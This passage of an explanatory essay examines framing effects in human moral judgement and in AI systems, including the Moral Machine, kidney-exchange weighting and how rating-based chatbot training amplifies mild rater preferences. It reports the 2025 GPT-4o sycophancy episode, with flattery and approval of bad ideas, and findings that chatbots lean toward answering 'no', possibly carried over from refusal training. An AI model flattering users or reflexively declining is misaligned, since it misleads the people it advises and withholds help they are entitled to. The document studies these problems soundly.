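| An ordinary conversational question | 34% |
| An instruction to work out both probabilities and rely on them | 23% |
| Both probabilities, already stated | 7% |

Stating both probabilities removed almost all the effect of the wording, since the models' answers differed 7% of the time even when they were given the same question twice. A developer could easily build this step into a chatbot, which would make its advice more consistent, though not necessarily better.

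Models that reason at length may be less affected by framing in simpler problems. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Gain or loss wording made little difference to models trained for mathematical reasoning, but it affected conversational models more than it affected people. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models, changed its advice in a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases. A model can compare gambles by calculating average payoffs, but whether to accept a risky treatment also depends on what the patient wants, which the question may not include.

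Giving a model more information about the options only partly reduces the effect of framing. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found that the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower under loss wording than under gain wording. When the models could read between two and four short cards about the options, the gap shrank in 17 of 18 comparisons, but it was reliably below 10 points in only two. Most of the cards also gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the gap may have shrunk because the models had more reason to choose the safe option, not because they were less sensitive to the wording.

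*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found that the way patients framed a question affected models' medical answers, and the estimated effect was about two and a half times as large in longer conversations as in single questions. Chatbots can also introduce their own framing when they summarise a text with a different emphasis from the original, a risk that *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines. These experiments measured what models wrote, not whether framing influences people who consult a chatbot more or less than people who decide alone.

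In finance, Bakshi and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 800 real household profiles. For each profile, they changed only the answer to the risk question, using the person's answers from 2007 and 2009. When those two answers differed, the recommended share in stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Asking a model the same thing twice changed the share by no more than about 4 points.

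Warning the models that such answers are unreliable made most of them more consistent, but it also raised the recommended share from 4% to 22% for people who said they were unwilling to take any risk. If those people meant what they said, the warning led the models to override their wishes.

A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, the client's answer differed by one level from the previous one, and the adviser asked about the change. If the client said the new answer was a slip, the advice ended up about 2 points from where it would have been without the slip, compared with 34 points when the adviser didn't ask. If the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved at least as far as it would have without the question. Real clients will give vaguer replies than the scripted ones, and some won't know which answer they meant.

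## Should intuitive moral judgements and quick ratings train automated systems?

Intuitive moral judgements and quick ratings are useful evidence of what people value, but a system that learns from them also learns the effects of the questions' wording, order and answer options. The stakes differ from those of a video feed because designers use some people's answers to decide what happens to others. The answers may determine which pedestrian a car spares, which patient gets a kidney or what a chatbot tells someone in trouble, and the people affected can't correct those answers.

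### Framing and order in moral judgement

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found the average effect of 0.50 mentioned earlier, or about 24 percentage points. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22, or about 11 points. More than four-fifths of the separate results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so relatively little of the evidence concerns lying, fairness or loyalty.

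The order in which people read moral dilemmas also affects their judgements. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "push" case, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. People judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just read the push case. This is a framing effect only in a loose sense, since the description of the switch case stays the same, but few people would say that the order of two stories affects what is right.

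Moral philosophers might be expected to do better, since they think about such cases for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two trolley cases and two versions of the disease problem, one of them about a nuclear accident. Instead of the push case, some people read a "drop" case, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

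| Answer | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Others who chose the gamble | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |
| Everyone who rated push and switch the same | 24% (switch first) | 45% (push first) |
| Everyone who rated drop and switch the same | 46% (switch first) | 70% (drop first) |
| Ethics specialists who rated their two trolley cases the same | 26% (switch first) | 56% (switch second) |

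Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had stable opinions about them, were no less susceptible to the effects of wording and order. Half of all the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the rest, but the effects on their answers were no smaller.

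This is a problem for the reflection argument, because these people were reflecting and knew that the description might matter. But they had to imagine the other description, because nobody showed them both versions of a problem and asked whether they wanted to answer both the same way.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five kinds of bias in moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, with the result described either as the five being saved or as the fisherman being killed. This wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. Framing still affected philosophers in a version of the disease problem, and across all five scenarios the difference between the groups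 was not significant. The philosophers' advantage in the shark case is weak evidence of expertise because it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of effects tested.

### Do moral intuitions need outside support?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such findings against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. His argument, published in 2008, runs roughly as follows:

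1. If people form a moral intuition in circumstances where it is unreliable, and ought to know this, they need independent support for it.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and people ought to know this.
4. So in those circumstances people need independent support for their moral intuitions.

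Demaree-Cotton's reply, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014), accepts the first step and disputes the next two. People also make mistakes about what they see, yet they are usually justified in believing their eyes. To show that an intuition is unreliable, Sinnott-Armstrong needed to show that the frame is likely to determine it, but he had not estimated that likelihood.

Demaree-Cotton took her estimates from published experiments. In one, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When participants read the case with a stranger as the buyer first and the case with a friend last, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. When they read the cases in reverse order, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers from this 22-point difference that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across the 30 statistically significant effects in her survey, an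 average of about 80% would have given the same answer. The remaining 20% is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is clearly too high.

She adds that the experiments mostly use strange and difficult dilemmas. People have firmer views on everyday matters, and research outside ethics suggests that firm attitudes are less affected by framing. For example, hardly anyone would approve of torturing a child because of a change in wording.

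Her 80% needs qualifying, mainly because none of the 30 effects comes from describing the same outcomes as gains or losses. Most come from changing the order of the cases, and a few from changing the agent from "Jim" or "John" to "you", which she reasonably thinks may be relevant. She left out the disease problem because it asks for a choice instead of a moral judgement. The philosophers' answers to that problem differ by 47 points between the two framings, so by her method only 53% would have given the same answer to both, slightly below the level Sinnott-Armstrong considered clearly too low.

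She also treats the gap between two groups as the share of people who would switch, when it is only the minimum. McDonald, Graves and colleagues criticise this inference. Among the Princeton students who answered the disease problem twice, the share who switched was double the gap. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave the same people both versions of several moral problems and concluded that the results strengthen the case against reliability.

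The third qualification favours Demaree-Cotton. If there is a right answer, someone whose yes-or-no answer depends on the frame is right in one of the two frames. So if 20% of judgements depend on the frame and both frames are equally common, framing makes only 10% of all judgements wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) that framing would be a problem even if it changed only a minority of moral judgements. Their later meta-analysis explains that how much unreliability is tolerable depends on the stakes. That seems right, and it makes the dispute easier for a designer than for a philosopher. A person who has to act at once may have only her intuition, but a designer can usually reword the question and ask again before building anything.

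### From individual judgements to a rule

An automated system usually turns many judgements into one rule. A rate of 80% then says little about the result, because what matters under majority rule is whether the frame moves the majority from one side to the other. These examples come from Demaree-Cotton's survey:

| Judgement | Share agreeing in each order | Estimated share who would not change | Does the majority change? |
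|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend about the car is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% and 66% | 78% | No |
| Killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing as a side effect (philosophers) | 62% and 46% | 84% | Yes |
| The agent in the switch case should not divert the trolley | 32% and 68% | 64% | Yes |

The philosophers' judgements in the second row changed less than the judgements about the car, but only the philosophers' judgements would produce a different rule. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate this effect on philosophers' principles in their later experiment. The majority changes sides in 9 of the 30 significant effects. A majority rule would give the same result in 20 of the others and a tie under one order in the remaining one.

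Automation can reduce the effect of framing as well as increase it. If most people support a rule in either question order, whether 88% or 66%, the system will apply it consistently, and the people swayed by the order won't affect the outcome. If support is close to half, a detail of the questionnaire can decide every case the system handles. A designer can find such questions by asking them both ways.

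Moral judgements also vary when nothing in the question changes. In a study described in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren, 2022), 288 people rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale and rated them again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, though most changes were small, and only 14% of people moved to or from a given verdict. Few of these changes seemed to come from reflection or discussion, and the changes tended not to last when people rated the dilemmas a third time.

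Random changes like these mostly average out in a large survey, but they matter more in a system meant to learn one person's values from a few answers.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to collect moral judgements for machines is the Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and chose which group should die. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex and social status. The site gathered about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

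Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned some of this data into an automated procedure. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people:

1. They described each outcome *x* as a list of numbers, such as how many children or elderly people survive.
2. For each person, they estimated a list of weights *w*, which measure how much each number matters to that person's choices.
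3. They averaged the weights to get a single model of all the voters. This saves time, since a car can't consult a million separate models in an emergency.
4. In a new dilemma, the system uses the averaged model to predict how the voters would rank the outcomes, and picks the winner.

In the second step, the chance that a person prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ(*w* · *x* − *w* · *y*)

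Here *w* · *x* is the weighted sum of the outcome's features, and Φ converts the difference between the two sums into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%.

The procedure was a proof of concept, and it gives a great many people a say, which is an advantage over following one philosopher's preferred theory. But it can only use the answers the website allowed. Visitors had to choose one group or the other, so they could not say that a feature such as age should make no difference.

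Suppose that 80% of people think age should be irrelevant and choose at random when two groups differ only in age, while the other 20% always save the younger group. The younger group then wins 60% of the choices (half of 80%, plus 20%). A system that averages the weight each person gives to age will get a positive number, because the weights are about zero for the 80% and positive for the rest. It will then save the younger group every time, even though 80% of people think age should be irrelevant.

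Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this by adding a third option, to treat the two groups equally. Because most people chose equal treatment, Bigman and Gray concluded that the apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the forced choice. The study changed the available options, so its result is not strictly a framing effect.

However, the third option, equal treatment, was also worded favourably, because few people like to reject something called "equal". In a second study with less favourable wording, the share choosing equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. An unpublished part of the Moral Machine avoided the word and instead let users set a slider for each feature.

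It is also unclear how a car should treat people equally. It could choose at random, or it could ignore age and sex but still save the larger group. Someone who picks "equal" may want either rule, and the two differ when, for example, five people are on one side and one is on the other. Still, the third option shows that a 60% vote is not enough to justify giving weight to age.

### Who should get the kidney?

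Choices about kidneys are closer to an existing use of software. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

Freedman and colleagues proposed breaking these ties with public judgements, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first presented in 2018. They first asked people which features of a patient ought to count. Others then chose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, past drinking and general health. The researchers used the choices to give each type of patient *i* a weight *wᵢ*, such that:

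P(*i* chosen over *j*) = *wᵢ* / (*wᵢ* + *wⱼ*)

For example, if one type of patient has a weight of 1 and another has 0.25, people should choose the first 80% of the time. The algorithm still maximized the number of transplants and used the weights only to break ties between sets of transplants. This limit is sensible because errors in the weights cannot reduce the number of people who get a kidney. Such errors can still change who is left out, and young, healthy patients who drank little gained at the expense of older, sicker ones.

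The estimated weights measure how often people chose one patient over another, not how much stronger they thought that patient's claim was. If everyone slightly prefers the younger of two patients, the weights will favour the younger patient as heavily as if everyone thought the older one had hardly any claim.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, notes that surveys used to train such systems almost always ask each question only once, and raises doubts about this practice. In its experiments, people answered the same questions about who should receive a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. They changed their answers to controversial questions roughly 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. A designer who repeats the questions can learn which weights come from firm judgements and which are close to guesses.

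Short comparisons also leave out how people reach their answers. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation in a 2025 study, some used rules of thumb to simplify the choice, some changed their minds as they talked, and some lacked confidence because they had too little information about the patients. A weighted sum fits none of this well. For example, someone might ignore drinking unless the patients are about the same age, and then give it a great deal of weight. A weighted sum would give drinking the same moderate weight in every choice.

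People can rank acts differently when they compare them than when they rate each one separately. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 people, some of which compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who judged each act separately rated the direct killing as worse. When people judged the two acts side by side, the ranking reversed, perhaps because the difference in lives saved is easier to see in a comparison. Systems trained on separate ratings and on paired choices could therefore learn opposite rules from the same population.

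### Filtering the judgements

Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, would keep moral intuitions as a starting point but choose among them more carefully. They think a panel of experts would overlook the variety of values in society, while following the majority's preferences could entrench prejudice. They propose collecting automatic moral judgements that people hold with confidence, using controlled experiments to reduce bias, and then asking people to justify the judgements to one another. They would leave any remaining disagreements to public debate and political decision.

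The experiments and the exchange of reasons are the useful parts of this plan. Confidence is a poor filter on its own, because philosophers with settled opinions were swayed by wording and order as much as the rest. It may work better for judgements about ordinary cruelty or dishonesty, where people's attitudes are firm and few researchers have found framing effects.

Another possibility is to ask people which considerations matter instead of asking for a verdict. Someone can be unsure whether to divert the trolley and still be certain that killing a bystander counts against it. In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) tested whether such judgements resist framing. In the first experiment, 199 people read a trolley case in which either "Abigail" or "you" faced the choice. Earlier researchers had found that this change affected verdicts, but it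 had no detectable effect on whether people thought that the bystander's death counted against acting, or that saving the five counted in favour.

But about a quarter of participants didn't agree that causing the bystander's death counted against the act at all. In a second experiment, 204 people judged both a switch case and a push case. For each consideration, 17% to 20% agreed that it counted in one case but not in the other. Andow concludes only that critics now must show that judgements of relevance are unreliable.

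People's judgements about which features are relevant could help a designer decide what to leave out of a model. Freedman and colleagues used such judgements this way when they asked which features of a patient should count. But these judgements don't determine how many years of age should offset a history of heavy drinking. Those weights have to come from judgements about particular cases or from a public decision about policy.

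### Training a chatbot on ratings

Chatbots learn from human judgements in much the same way as the kidney algorithm. A rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score *r*, so that:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

This is the kidney formula with each weight equal to e^*r*. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

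People who rate a chatbot's replies may be rating the framing as well as the content. Suppose a chatbot describes an operation by its survival rate half the time and by its death rate the other half, and 60% of raters prefer the survival rate. The odds in favour of that framing are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour, the best-scoring chatbot will give the survival rate with odds of 1.5^(1/λ). At λ = 1, that is 60% of the time, the same as the raters' preference. At λ = 0.1, it is about 98% of the time.

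A mild preference among raters can thus become a nearly fixed habit in the trained system, even if nobody intended it. Raters who prefer hopeful replies have not said that patients should never see the death rate. The same arithmetic applies to anything else that makes a reply slightly more pleasant to read, including praise.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found the new version too flattering and too ready to approve of bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can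 favour agreeable replies.

Thumbs-up data is an extreme case of an unaided judgement. The rater is the person being flattered, clicks immediately, and usually can't see a blunter reply for comparison. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may like an enthusiastic answer today and regret it in six months, when her click is already in the training data. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the thumbs data alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that data caused.

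The checks before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its manner was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later said this had been the wrong decision. The testers' unease was also an intuition, but it was based on long experience with earlier models, so the company had more reason to trust it than many quick approvals from the people being flattered.

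A developer could still use thumbs data to detect faults, since a sudden rise in thumbs-down clicks is a good sign that something has broken. But a rise in thumbs-up clicks is weak evidence that the advice has improved. To judge the advice, the developer could ask some users to rate it again after they have acted on it, or show raters a flattering and a candid reply together and ask which they would want a friend to receive.

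### Do language models have moral framing effects of their own?

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, PNAS, 2025), several language models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing better consequences, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did.

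A second study with 474 people found that most of the models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet, which is the opposite advice. A third study with 491 people found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

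The models tested are now several generations old, so current chatbots may not show biases of the same size. Wording still affected newer models in the 2026 tests of advice about health, money, careers and legal rights, but those tests changed how a probability was stated, not whether "yes" meant acting or holding back.

Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning, the training that turns a general language model into a chatbot. Their results suggest that both biases came mainly from this stage. This doesn't show that the raters were responsible, because fine-tuning usually includes example conversations as well as ratings. One possible explanation is that developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the chatbots then also tend to answer "no" to questions where "no" is not the cautious answer.

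The people in the study had no bias towards "no", so the chatbot's bias can't be a copy of the public's moral intuitions. Better raters alone might therefore not remove it. A developer can test for the bias by asking each moral question in both forms, and the chatbot can do the same before it answers. If the two answers conflict, the chatbot would do better to set out the considerations on each side than to give the user the verdict her phrasing produced.
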